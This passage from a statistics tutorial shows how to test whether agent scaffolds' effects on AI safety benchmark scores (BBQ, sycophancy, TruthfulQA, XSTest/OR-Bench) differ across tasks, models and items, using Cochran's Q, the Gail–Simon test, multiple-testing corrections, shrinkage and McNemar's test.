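The registered test of whether scaffolds have the same effect on every benchmark gave χ² = 938.0 on 9 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻¹⁹⁵). The 5% critical value is 16.9, so sampling error over items can't plausibly explain the result. Gringras repeated the test without Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped to build the test software, and the statistic rose slightly to 969.6. The difference in effect between benchmarks therefore doesn't depend on that model.

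The omnibus test does not identify which scaffolds' effects differ between tasks. It rejects the hypothesis if any of the nine terms is far enough from zero. Map-reduce's effects ranged from −19 to +7 pp across tasks, and this alone could have made the result highly significant, even if each of the other two scaffolds had the same effect on every task.

Gringras also tested whether all four conditions had the same TruthfulQA score and obtained χ² = 1,027.9 on 3 degrees of freedom. One scaffold, map-reduce, accounted for nearly all of that value. Without it, the statistic fell to 35.7 on 2 degrees of freedom, which is still significant.

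A large χ² also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, since the statistic grows with the number of items even when the true effects stay the same. Gringras therefore also measured the interaction as a share of the variance in all safe-or-unsafe scores. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, the scaffold 0.5%, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark 1.5%. Differences in a scaffold's effect between benchmarks thus explained about three times as much variance as its average effect. All these shares look small because responses vary so much from item to item, even within the same model, scaffold and benchmark, and 77.6% of the variance remained unexplained. The interaction's 1.5% includes the gap of almost 12 pp between the multi-agent scaffold's effects on BBQ and TruthfulQA.

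An analyst can find out which scaffolds have effects that differ between tasks by testing each scaffold's three interaction terms together, on 3 degrees of freedom. This test requires the item-level data or the full matrix V, but a similar test can be done with only the published task effects and intervals.

### Cochran's Q

*Cochran's Q*, a statistic from meta-analysis, measures how far a set of estimates scatters around its average, relative to the standard errors. Each task gets the weight uₖ = 1/SEₖ², so precise estimates count for more. The average and Q are

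d̄ = Σ uₖdₖ ÷ Σ uₖ

Q = Σ uₖ(dₖ − d̄)²

where dₖ is the effect on task k. If the true effect is the same on all K tasks, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With two tasks, Q is simply the square of their difference divided by its standard error. For the falls of 4 and 2 pp above, it is 0.62 on 1 degree of freedom, with the same p-value of 0.43.

For the multi-agent scaffold, we start from the task effects and 90% intervals in the earlier table. A 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors wide. The BBQ interval runs from −8.58 to −6.48 pp, so its standard error is 2.10 / 3.29 = 0.64 pp. The other rows use the same method, and we calculated all columns after the effect ourselves.

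| Task | Effect (pp) | Standard error (pp) | Weight uₖ | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −7.55 | 0.64 | 2.45 | 124.8 |
| Sycophancy | +2.06 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 11.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.13 | 0.58 | 2.94 | 60.8 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −0.48 | 0.46 | 4.68 | 0.0 |

The weighted average is −0.42 pp. It differs from the published pooled effect of −0.8 pp because it weights benchmarks by precision rather than by number of items. The contributions add up to a Q of about 197 on 3 degrees of freedom, above the significance threshold of 7.8. Almost all of Q comes from BBQ and TruthfulQA, which lie on opposite sides of the average.

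The table below gives the same calculation for all three scaffolds, with two further measures, I² and τ.

| Scaffold | Q (3 df) | I² | τ (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57 | 95% | 2.1 |
| Multi-agent | 197 | 98% | 4.8 |
| Map-reduce | 512 | 99% | 10.1 |

The effects of all three scaffolds vary significantly across benchmarks, so the omnibus result does not come from map-reduce alone. The three Q values need not add up to 938, because the regression uses odds and accounts for the scaffolds' shared baseline.

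Almost all of ReAct's heterogeneity comes from its 5.24 pp drop on XSTest/OR-Bench. Without that task, Q falls to 2.7 on 2 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.26). For the multi-agent scaffold, Q is still 39 without BBQ, so the remaining three effects also differ from one another. These follow-up figures are descriptive, because removing the most extreme task after seeing the results makes the others look more alike. A non-significant Q on three tasks is also weak evidence that their effects are equal, since the test has low power with so few tasks.

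### What I² and τ measure

I² is the estimated share of the variation between task effects that is due to heterogeneity and not to sampling error:

I² = (Q − df)/Q

or zero if Q is smaller than its degrees of freedom. For the multi-agent scaffold it is (197 − 3)/197, or 98%. This does not mean that the differences between tasks are large. It means that they are large compared with the standard errors, which depend on the size of the study.

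If the same four multi-agent effects had come from a study with a sixteenth of the items (50 BBQ questions instead of 800), the standard errors would be four times as large, Q would be about 12, and I² would be 76%. With one sixty-fourth of the items, Q would be about 3 and I² about 2%, even though the estimated effects would still be the same. So if one scaffold has an I² of 98% in a large study and another has 30% in a small study, you can't tell from those values which scaffold's effects vary more between tasks.

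The *between-task standard deviation* τ is more useful for that comparison, because it is in percentage points. It estimates how widely the true task effects scatter around their average, after removing sampling error. A common estimate is

τ² = (Q − df) ÷ (Σuₖ − Σuₖ²/Σuₖ)

again with a minimum of zero. For the multi-agent scaffold this gives τ = 4.8 pp, more than twice the 2 pp equivalence margin. In the study with a sixteenth of the items, the estimate would still be 4.2 pp.

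With four tasks, the size of the heterogeneity is uncertain even when there is clear evidence that it exists. If the true task effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the multi-agent τ runs from roughly 3 to 19 pp (our calculation). Adding items to each benchmark would barely narrow this interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only four tasks.

The value of τ also affects how far the average generalises. The pooled multi-agent effect is precise for these four benchmarks in these proportions. Treating them as a sample from a wider range of safety tasks requires adding τ² to the variance of each task effect. The average effect is then about −0.5 pp, with a 95% interval from roughly −5.2 to +4.3 pp (our calculation), which is far too wide to show equivalence at ±2 pp. Even this interval is optimistic, because it treats τ as known and the benchmarks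 as a random sample, whereas evaluators choose benchmarks for their topic, popularity and ease of scoring.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

Q requires the sampling errors of the task effects to be independent. In the scaffolding study each item belongs to one task, and Gringras obtained the intervals by resampling whole items, so the condition holds at least approximately. It would fail if an evaluator treated two scores from the same responses as separate tasks, for example the accuracy and the bias score on BBQ. The variance of the difference between two effects is then

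SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂

where r is the correlation between their sampling errors. If r is positive, the formula for independent estimates overstates this variance and the test misses differences it should find. If r is negative, the test finds too many. An evaluator with the item-level scores can avoid the problem by resampling items and recomputing all the task effects together.

Q also accounts only for sampling error. If an automatic judge scores scaffolded responses more leniently than direct ones, it shifts the measured effect on the tasks it scores. In the scaffolding study, only XSTest/OR-Bench used an automatic judge, so a difference between it and the other tasks could partly reflect the scoring method, even if the p-value is very small.

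Like the regression, Q treats the models as fixed. It also compares tasks fairly only if the same models answered all of them. Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results, so a gap between sycophancy and another task could come partly from the missing model. All six models answered BBQ and TruthfulQA, and the 11.7 pp gap between those two tasks is more than 13 times its standard error (our calculation), so the conclusion that the multi-agent effects differ between tasks doesn't depend on the sycophancy results.

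### Odds ratios and percentage points

The regression and the Q calculation above test slightly different hypotheses. The regression tests whether the odds ratio is the same in every task, while the Q calculation tests whether the change in percentage points is the same. Unless the effect is zero, both can be true only for certain combinations of baselines.

A condition with an odds ratio of 0.8 lowers the odds from 49 to 39.2 on a task with a 98% baseline, so the score falls to 97.5%, a loss of 0.5 pp. On a task with a 34% baseline, about the level of the sycophancy questions, the score falls to 29.2%, a loss of 4.8 pp. The regression would show no interaction, but a large enough study would find significant heterogeneity in percentage points. Conversely, a loss of 5 pp on both tasks means an odds ratio of 0.27 on the first and 0.79 on the second.

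The choice of scale changes how uneven the real map-reduce effects look. In percentage points, the fall on TruthfulQA (19.4 pp) is 2.3 times the fall on BBQ (8.3 pp). The gap is smaller in log odds because BBQ started from a higher score. The odds fell by about 65% on TruthfulQA and 52% on BBQ, so the fall in log odds is only 1.4 times as large on TruthfulQA (our calculation).

Baselines can also create patterns across many tasks. Over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, Gringras found that higher scores under direct prompting tended to go with larger losses under map-reduce (rank correlation −0.41, p = 0.0495). The limits of the scale could produce some of this correlation, because a score near zero has little room to fall and a score near 100% has little room to rise. Chance could produce some of it too, because the loss is calculated from the baseline, so a baseline that is too high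 by luck makes the loss look larger.

Percentage points suit deployment decisions because they translate directly into numbers of unsafe responses. Gringras reports the *number needed to harm*, the average number of queries per additional unsafe response, which is 1 divided by the fall in the proportion of safe responses. For map-reduce it is 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ. A condition with the same odds ratio of 0.8 everywhere would cause one additional unsafe response in about 205 queries at the 98% baseline and one in about 21 at the 34% baseline, a difference that would matter to anyone running the system. Equivalence margins such as ±2 pp are also in percentage points, so a heterogeneity test that accompanies them should use the same scale.

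Odds ratios are useful for testing whether a condition acts with similar strength on tasks of different difficulty. They are also safer for predicting the effect on a task with a different baseline, since subtracting a fixed 5 pp from a score of 3% would give a negative score. But the logistic model doesn't guarantee that a constant odds ratio describes the effects of scaffolds well, so this has to be checked against data.

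Pooling models can also move an odds ratio closer to 1, even when the odds ratio is the same for every model. Suppose two models answer a task, one with a baseline of 98% and the other with 34%, and a scaffold has an odds ratio of 0.8 for each. Their average score falls from 66.0% to 63.3%, which is an odds ratio of 0.89. A regression with a term for each model avoids this distortion. Changes in percentage points don't have this problem, because averaging the models' changes always gives the change in their average score.

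An evaluator with item-level scores can test both hypotheses. An ordinary linear regression on the safe-or-unsafe scores, with the same terms and clustering by item, gives interaction coefficients in percentage points. For BBQ and TruthfulQA under the multi-agent scaffold, that coefficient is about 11.7 pp. It is best to choose the main scale before seeing the data, so that the evaluator can't pick whichever one makes the effects look more alike or more different.

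The choice between percentage points and log odds matters most when all the effects have the same sign. For a single model on a single task, an increase in percentage points is also an increase in odds, so no change of scale can make a gain on one task equal to a loss on another. The multi-agent results are heterogeneous on either scale. Our rough calculation from the published rates gives a Q of about 190 in log odds, close to the 197 in percentage points.

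## Estimating each task effect and detecting reversals

The effects of all three scaffolds differ between tasks by more than sampling error can explain. That alone does not show that gains and losses cancel, because a condition that lowers every score, some by 2 pp and others by 10 pp, would also produce a significant interaction. Cancellation requires effects with opposite signs, which take a different test to detect.

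Medical statisticians draw the same distinction when a treatment works differently in different groups of patients. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of a large meta-analysis in which tamoxifen helped patients with early breast cancer whether or not their tumours had oestrogen receptors, but helped more when they did. The benefit varied in size but not in direction.

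The same article also uses the term "qualitative interaction" when a treatment helps one group and does nothing for another. ReAct would qualify under that definition, because it lowers the XSTest/OR-Bench score and barely changes the other three. A stricter definition that requires opposite signs is more useful for interpreting an average, because it distinguishes effects that cancel out from a single effect diluted by others near zero.

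### The Gail–Simon test

A mix of positive and negative estimates is not enough to establish a reversal. The multi-agent scaffold and ReAct both have negative estimates on BBQ and XSTest/OR-Bench and positive estimates on sycophancy and TruthfulQA. If a condition had no effect on any of four tasks, sampling error alone would produce a mix of signs seven times out of eight.

Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, developed a test that also considers how precise each estimate is. The null hypothesis is that no two true effects have opposite signs. They may differ in size by any amount. The test has four steps:

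1. Divide each task effect by its standard error to get a z-score.
2. Square each z-score.
3. Add up the squares for the tasks with positive effects and, separately, for the tasks with negative effects.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value, which is about 5.4 for four tasks at the 5% level.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives the same calculation as a formula. With G for the test statistic, it is

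G = min(Σ zₖ² over tasks with dₖ > 0, Σ zₖ² over tasks with dₖ < 0)

The smaller sum measures the evidence for the direction with less support. If it is large, there is strong evidence of both gains and losses. We calculated the z-scores below from the published task effects and their 90% intervals.

| Task | ReAct z | ReAct z² | Multi-agent z | Multi-agent z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.67 | 0.4 | −11.83 | 139.9 |
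| Sycophancy | +0.33 | 0.1 | +2.76 | 7.6 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.54 | 2.4 | +7.08 | 50.1 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −7.63 | 58.2 | −1.04 | 1.1 |
| Sum for positive effects | | 2.5 | | 57.7 |
| Sum for negative effects | | 58.6 | | 141.0 |

The smaller sum for the multi-agent scaffold is about 58, more than ten times the critical value, so this is a clear reversal (p < 10⁻¹²). Map-reduce also shows a reversal. Its smaller sum is 44, nearly all of it from the gain on XSTest/OR-Bench. ReAct's smaller sum is about 2.5 (p ≈ 0.21). Its effects differ in size, but the data do not establish that any of them is positive.

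The critical value has to limit false positives even in the hardest case that the null hypothesis allows, which is a very large effect on one task and no effect on the other three. Each of those three estimates then has an even chance of falling on the opposite side of zero from the large one. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, and the sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. SAS combines the two distributions to get the p-value, which for K tasks is

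p = Σ B(h) × P(χ²ₕ > G), for h from 1 to K − 1

where B(h) is the probability of h heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For two tasks, the 5% critical value is 2.71, so each effect must lie at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, on opposite sides.

ReAct's result is still null, and a small gain on TruthfulQA remains possible, since the 90% interval for that gain ends at +1.29 pp. TruthfulQA has about a third of the weight, so even a gain of that size would add only about 0.4 pp to the average, while the loss on XSTest/OR-Bench subtracts about 1 pp.

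An evaluator who only needs to know whether any task got worse can use the sum for the negative effects alone. The null hypothesis is then that no effect is negative, and the critical value for four tasks rises to about 6.5 (our calculation), because all four estimates could be negative by chance. ReAct's sum of 58.6 is far above this value, so ReAct made at least one task worse.

Held's *gailSimon* provides an R function that runs the test for a reversal using a list of effects and their standard errors. Like Cochran's Q, the test assumes that the estimates are independent and approximately normal.

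### Why the test can miss a reversal

The test needs good evidence in both directions, so it misses many real reversals. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) gives an upper limit on its power for a trial with ten equal subgroups and an 80% chance of detecting its average effect. If the treatment harms two subgroups by as much as it helps the average patient, the test finds the reversal at most 35% of the time. If it harms only one subgroup, the limit is 22%.

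They also simulated six kinds of reversal. In the two where gains and losses were equally large, the test found the reversal 76% and 54% of the time. In the other four, where the losses were smaller than the gains, it found the reversal only 4% to 16% of the time. The ordinary interaction test was significant in at least 77% of the same simulated trials. Boos and colleagues warn that researchers who find a significant interaction but no reversal may wrongly conclude that the variation is unimportant.

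The *range test* is an alternative that uses only the highest and lowest z-scores. With four tasks, it reports a reversal if the highest is above about +2.12 and the lowest is below about −2.12 (our calculation). The multi-agent scaffold easily meets both conditions, but ReAct does not, because its highest z-score is 1.54. In the simulations, the range test was about as powerful as the Gail–Simon test. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both as biased and not very powerful. A biased test detects some real reversals less often than its nominal false-positive rate. For example, when two tasks have tiny true effects in opposite directions, the Gail–Simon test at the 5% level reports a reversal only about 0.5% of the time.

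If the evidence is borderline, the result can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Boos and colleagues reproduce two analyses of four patient subgroups from Gail and Simon. The first measures the difference in the share of patients free of disease after three years, and its smaller sum is 4.3, below the critical value of 5.4. The second uses the log relative hazard, which compares how fast events occur over time, and its smaller sum is 6.5. Each subgroup's effect has the same sign in both analyses, but only the second shows a significant reversal. We calculated both sums from the published estimates.

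Because reversals are so hard to detect, Boos and colleagues suggest measuring how much the effects vary relative to their average, by dividing the standard deviation of the true effects by the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 1 means that about 16% have the opposite sign to the average, and a ratio of 2 means about 31%. But the ratio becomes unstable when the average is close to zero. We calculate a ratio of about 11 for the multi-agent scaffold, mostly because the average is so small. In such cases, the between-task standard deviation τ is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the average.

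### Correcting for several tests

Once the effects clearly differ, an evaluator will want to know which tasks changed. As with the interaction terms, separate tests raise the chance of a false positive. If a condition has no effect on any task, the chance of at least one significant result in m independent tests at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

which is 19% for four tests and 46% for twelve. The scaffolding study has twelve task effects. They are not fully independent, because the three scaffolds share a baseline, so 46% is only a rough guide.

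The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m. The *Holm correction* also keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related, and it finds at least as many effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that result and all later ones count as non-significant.

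The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k results with the smallest p-values as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones. The example below uses four invented p-values.

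| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Holm accepts only the first result, because the second misses its threshold and the procedure stops there. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all four.

Holm suits a short list of comparisons where even one false positive would be a serious error, such as a published claim that a scaffold improves truthfulness. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through many tasks for ones to examine further, where a few false positives are acceptable. Gringras uses Holm for the three main comparisons between scaffolds and direct prompting, and Benjamini–Hochberg to mark significant differences across individual models and benchmarks.

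We estimated p-values for the twelve task effects from their intervals. Six are extremely small. The seventh smallest, for the multi-agent gain on sycophancy, is about 0.006. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/12 (0.0042) but below the Holm threshold, which rises to 0.05/6 (0.0083) once six p-values have passed. The same seven effects are significant under Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, and the other five are significant under neither.

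The corrected p-value also depends on which tests an evaluator counts as one family. Gringras corrected the sycophancy result for the three scaffolds tested on that benchmark and reported p = 0.009. If all twelve effects are counted as one family, we estimate that the Holm-corrected p-value is about 0.035. An evaluator who chooses the family after seeing the results can often find one in which a favoured effect remains significant.

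Correcting for multiple tests makes real harms harder to find. In a family of twelve tests, the effect with the smallest p-value must be about 2.9 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 2.0, so the smallest effect that a test detects 80% of the time is about a third larger. In a safety evaluation, missing a harmed task may be worse than investigating a false alarm, in which case it is reasonable to select tasks with a lenient threshold, report the number of tests, and recheck the selected tasks on new items.

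Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) show in *Enmo Safety* how much the number of tests can matter. They tested a software wrapper that gives a language model safety instructions and marks untrusted text. On six models, they compared the share of unsafe responses to attack prompts with and without the wrapper. These comparisons are across models instead of tasks, but the statistical problem is the same. With the wrapper, the share fell from 12.9% to 7.1% on one model (p = 0.035) and from 10.2% to 3.6% on another (p = 0.036). They call both reductions significant in the abstract without giving the number of tests, but say in the limitations section that these are two of eighteen uncorrected tests.

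With no real effects, eighteen independent tests would produce 0.9 false positives on average, and two or more about 23% of the time. Neither reduction remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Holm would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0028, and Benjamini–Hochberg would require the second smallest to be below 0.0056.

Khan and colleagues argue that the pattern across models matters more than either p-value, because the two reductions came from the two models that were least safe without the wrapper. That is plausible, but a model with more unsafe responses also has more room to improve, which makes a significant reduction easier to find. Testing those two models on new prompts would be fairer.

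### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

Corrections for multiple comparisons change which effects count as significant but don't change the estimates. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually larger than the true effect, because an estimate is more likely to be the largest when noise has inflated it.

A *hierarchical model* addresses this by treating the true task effects as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation τ of that distribution from all the tasks, and then pulls each task's estimate towards the mean:

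adjusted effect = μ + B(dₖ − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + SEₖ²)

This pull is called *shrinkage*, and B is the shrinkage factor. When the true effects vary a lot and the estimate is precise, B is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves. As the true effects vary less or the estimate gets noisier, B falls toward 0 and the estimate moves closer to the mean.

Suppose a task appears to lose 5 pp with a standard error of 2 pp, in a set of tasks with μ = 0 and τ = 1 pp. Then B is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the adjusted effect is −1 pp. The 95% interval was −8.9 to −1.1 pp before adjustment and is −2.8 to +0.8 pp after it, so the apparent harm is no longer distinguishable from zero. If effects of 5 pp are as rare among such tasks as τ = 1 pp implies, most of the noisy −5 pp estimate is probably due to chance.

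Evaluators of AI systems already use models of this kind. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results. A Bayesian version can also account for uncertainty in μ and τ, which the simple formula treats as known. This matters here because four tasks are too few to estimate τ precisely.

Shrinkage barely changes the scaffolding results because several models answered hundreds of items on each benchmark. The multi-agent loss on BBQ shrinks from 7.6 to 7.4 pp, and ReAct's loss on XSTest/OR-Bench from 5.2 to 4.8 pp (our calculations, using estimates of τ from Cochran's Q).

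The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide harm confined to one task. If most tasks do not change, the model estimates a small τ and shrinks the harmed task's effect as if it were noise. Suppose a study with a sixteenth of the items, including about 31 XSTest/OR-Bench prompts, had produced the same four ReAct estimates. The standard errors would be four times as large, the estimate of τ would fall to about 0.9 pp, and the estimated loss on XSTest/OR-Bench would shrink from 5.2 to about 1.0 pp (our calculation). The full study shows that the loss is real and close to 5 pp, so the adjusted estimate would have been far too small.

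Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the small study could not have reliably shown this loss even without shrinkage. Its unadjusted p-value would have been about 0.06, and many losses of that size in small studies are false alarms. Shrinkage also reduces the average error across tasks if the assumed distribution is roughly right. Analysts can also choose a distribution that allows for occasional extreme effects, which shrinks outliers less, or shrink each estimate only towards those for similar tasks.

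The reply holds for average error, but a decision about safety may depend on the worst task. Four tasks are also too few to determine which distribution is right, so how far an outlier moves depends largely on the analyst's assumption. We would therefore look for harm in the unadjusted effects and their intervals, and use the adjusted effects to predict what a repeat of the study would find. If a task's adjusted and unadjusted effects differ by several percentage points, the task needs more items.

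### Registering tasks and directions in advance

An evaluator can also reduce the multiplicity problem by registering a few predictions before collecting data. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends giving more weight to a significant interaction if it comes from a small number of subgroup analyses defined in advance. The four predictions that Gringras registered about individual tasks turned out as follows:

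| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The multi-agent scaffold reduces sycophancy | Non-sycophantic answers rose by 2.1 pp (p = 0.009) | Confirmed |
| The multi-agent scaffold increases over-refusal | Over-refusal went from 30.9% to 32.0% (p = 0.10) | Not confirmed |
| Scaffolds lead to more "unknown" answers on ambiguous BBQ questions | Multi-agent: 96.8% to 98.6% (p ≈ 10⁻⁶). ReAct: no significant rise | Not confirmed |
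| Scaffolds do not change TruthfulQA scores | ReAct +0.9 pp, multi-agent +4.1 pp, map-reduce −19.3 pp | Disconfirmed |

The third prediction failed because it covered scaffolds in general and only the multi-agent scaffold clearly behaved as expected. A looser reading after the fact could have counted it as a success. The fourth prediction failed clearly for two scaffolds, but ReAct's effect on TruthfulQA was equivalent to zero within ±2 pp. A prediction of no change should therefore include an equivalence margin.

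Naming the tasks in advance also makes a reversal easier to detect. Suppose an evaluator finds effects of +4 and −4 pp on two tasks, each with a standard error of 2 pp, and no change on two others. In a Gail–Simon test on all four tasks, the smaller sum is 4, below the critical value of 5.4 (p ≈ 0.10). If the evaluator had registered a reversal between the first two tasks, they could test those two alone. The smaller sum would still be 4, but the critical value would be 2.71, so the test would detect a reversal (p ≈ 0.02). That p-value would be invalid if the evaluator had chosen the two most extreme tasks after seeing the results.

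An evaluator who registers the predicted direction of an effect beforehand can use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value of an effect in that direction. For example, a two-sided p-value of 0.10 becomes 0.05. An effect in the other direction then cannot count as significant in that test.

Registration also limits the choice of analysis, which matters when gains and losses nearly cancel. In the main analysis, Gringras found a small but significant fall in average safety for the multi-agent scaffold. In an exploratory analysis of five models, 74.2% of 384 combinations of nine analytic choices showed a significant improvement instead. Someone free to choose among these analyses after seeing the data could have reported either result.

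None of the four predictions anticipated the most important effect, the multi-agent scaffold's large loss on disambiguated BBQ questions. Gringras then tested scaffolds that made the same four calls with different instructions. The strictest instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 pp. With minimal instructions, accuracy changed by less than 4 pp in every model, so the number of calls alone does not explain the loss. The registered protocol called for new questions, but all 300 BBQ questions in the follow-up had also appeared in the main study. The follow-up helps explain the loss on those questions, but an independent confirmation would need questions that were not used to discover it.

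## Cancellation between models and items within one task

A task effect is itself an average over the models in a study, the parts of a benchmark and the items. Gains and losses at any of these levels can offset each other, so a task can show a null result even though the condition changed many of its scores.

### Opposing effects between models

In the scaffolding study, 33.8% of answers were non-sycophantic under direct prompting and 34.2% under map-reduce, a change of +0.4 percentage points. The table below breaks this change down by model, using the rates Gringras reports. All changes are in percentage points, and we calculated the ReAct and multi-agent changes for each model ourselves.

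| Model | Non-sycophantic, direct prompting | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | −1.8 | +1.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | +6.8 | +2.4 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | −0.9 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | −0.2 | +4.6 | +18.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | −2.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| All five | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.4 |

On the same questions, map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. An interaction test covering all three scaffolds, with models in place of tasks, confirms that the scaffolds' effects on sycophancy differ between models (χ² = 183.9 on 12 degrees of freedom, p < 10⁻³²). For map-reduce alone, we calculate a Cochran's Q of about 88 on 4 degrees of freedom. The smaller sum in the Gail–Simon test is about 32, against a critical value of 6.5 for five groups, so the effect clearly changes direction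 between models. Both calculations assume the responses are independent, which is only roughly true, but the results are far beyond their thresholds.

The models' starting points explain some of the contrast. Only 11.0% of Llama 4's answers were non-sycophantic under direct prompting, so its score could not have fallen as much as Opus's did. Unreadable answers may also contribute, because the study counts them as unsafe. Across the three multiple-choice tasks combined, the share of unreadable Opus answers rose from 0.3% to 5.7% under map-reduce. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on those tasks from 14.7 to 10.7 pp.

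A task effect that passes an equivalence test can still combine different effects on different models. ReAct's effect on sycophancy is equivalent to zero within ±2 pp, yet DeepSeek's score rose by 6.8 pp while the other four models' scores fell slightly. If we treat the responses as independent, DeepSeek's gain is about 2.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.03), which is weak evidence given that it is the largest of five effects. But the equivalence test does not rule out a real gain on DeepSeek, because the test limits only the average over the models.

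Effects averaged over all tasks also differ between models. The multi-agent average is −0.8 pp, but Llama 4 gained 3.8 pp while GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 pp. The other three models each changed by less than 1.5 pp.

Anyone who deploys a scaffold runs it with a particular model, so they need the results for that model. The average also depends on which models the evaluator included. Without Opus, the average map-reduce effect on sycophancy would be +4.8 pp, and without Llama 4 it would be −4.1 pp (our calculation). The first version of the study included responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* gives that version's average sycophancy effects as +2.1 to +2.5 pp for the three scaffolds. The effects on Opus and Llama 4 were the same as in the revised version.

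### Opposing effects between parts of a benchmark

The multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ comes entirely from the disambiguated questions, where it scores 17 pp lower. On the ambiguous questions, it gains less than 2 pp. The sample contains equal numbers of each type, so the loss outweighs the gain. By our calculation, if about 90% of the questions had been ambiguous, the two effects would have cancelled and BBQ would have shown no change.

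More frequent "unknown" answers could produce both effects. In the follow-up experiment on review instructions, the strictest instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers on disambiguated questions from 9.4% to 31.6%. Mistral's accuracy on those questions fell by 44 percentage points.

Two similar losses on BBQ can also have different causes. Map-reduce lowered the BBQ score by 8.3 pp, close to the multi-agent scaffold's 7.6 pp. But map-reduce raised DeepSeek's share of biased choices on ambiguous questions from 2.7% to 28.9%, a problem that needs a different remedy from answering "unknown" too often.

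On XSTest/OR-Bench, map-reduce made some models answer more of the harmless prompts and others refuse fewer of the harmful ones. GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, while Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 11.2 pp. Because three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, GPT-5.2's improvement adds 15 pp to its overall score, while Llama 4's loss subtracts only 2.8 pp. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmful prompts would have to fall by 60 pp to cancel its gain on harmless ones (our calculations).

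The opposing effects behind the multi-agent scaffold's null result on XSTest/OR-Bench were much smaller. Over-refusal rose by about 1 pp, which lowered the score by 0.8 pp. Since the total effect was −0.5 pp, we calculate that refusals of harmful prompts rose by only 1 or 2 pp on average, assuming the published figures cover the same responses.

### Opposing effects between items

One model's score on one part of a benchmark is still an average over items. Gringras compared each item's score under direct prompting with its score under each scaffold and counted the flips. The highest flip rate was on a control task of 500 multiple-choice questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. Gringras used this task to check whether scaffolds disrupt factual recall. It has no safety content and is not part of the pooled safety scores.

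Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers on this control switched between correct and incorrect, while accuracy changed by only −0.8 pp. These two figures are enough to work out how many answers moved in each direction. If F is the flip rate and N is the net change, then

share that improved = (F + N)/2

share that worsened = (F − N)/2

which gives about 15.1% and 15.9%. With six models and 500 questions, map-reduce turned roughly 450 wrong answers into right ones and 475 right answers into wrong ones (our calculation).

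Part of the cancellation comes from differences between models. Opus gained 10.8 pp on the control under map-reduce, so the other five models must have lost about 3 pp on average (our calculation). But a 3 pp loss accounts for only a small part of the 30.9% flip rate.

### What McNemar's test can detect

*McNemar's test* is the usual significance test for paired scores of this kind. It ignores the items that kept their score and compares the number of flips in one direction, b, with the number in the other, c. If the condition has no net effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and the statistic

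χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The statistic depends on the difference between b and c, so it is zero whenever they are equal, however many answers flipped. In the sycophancy data for map-reduce, answers improved in 336 of 2,473 pairs and worsened in 330. The statistic is 0.05 (p ≈ 0.8), although 27% of the answers flipped (our calculation from the published counts).

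Equal numbers of flips in each direction can hide a net effect. If 40 items get worse and 10 get better, McNemar's statistic is 18, which is highly significant. If another 100 items flip in each direction, the net loss is still 30 items, but the statistic drops to 3.6 (p ≈ 0.06).

McNemar's test can find opposing effects if the evaluator splits the items into suitable groups. Many of the sycophancy prompts describe the user's politics, values or opinions, and map-reduce sometimes repeats these details in its sub-questions. Gringras compared the answers with and without such details in the sub-questions:

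| Details about the user in the sub-questions | Pairs | Improved | Worsened | Net change (pp) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1,528 | 241 | 176 | +4.3 | 0.002 |
| Present | 945 | 95 | 154 | −6.2 | 0.0002 |

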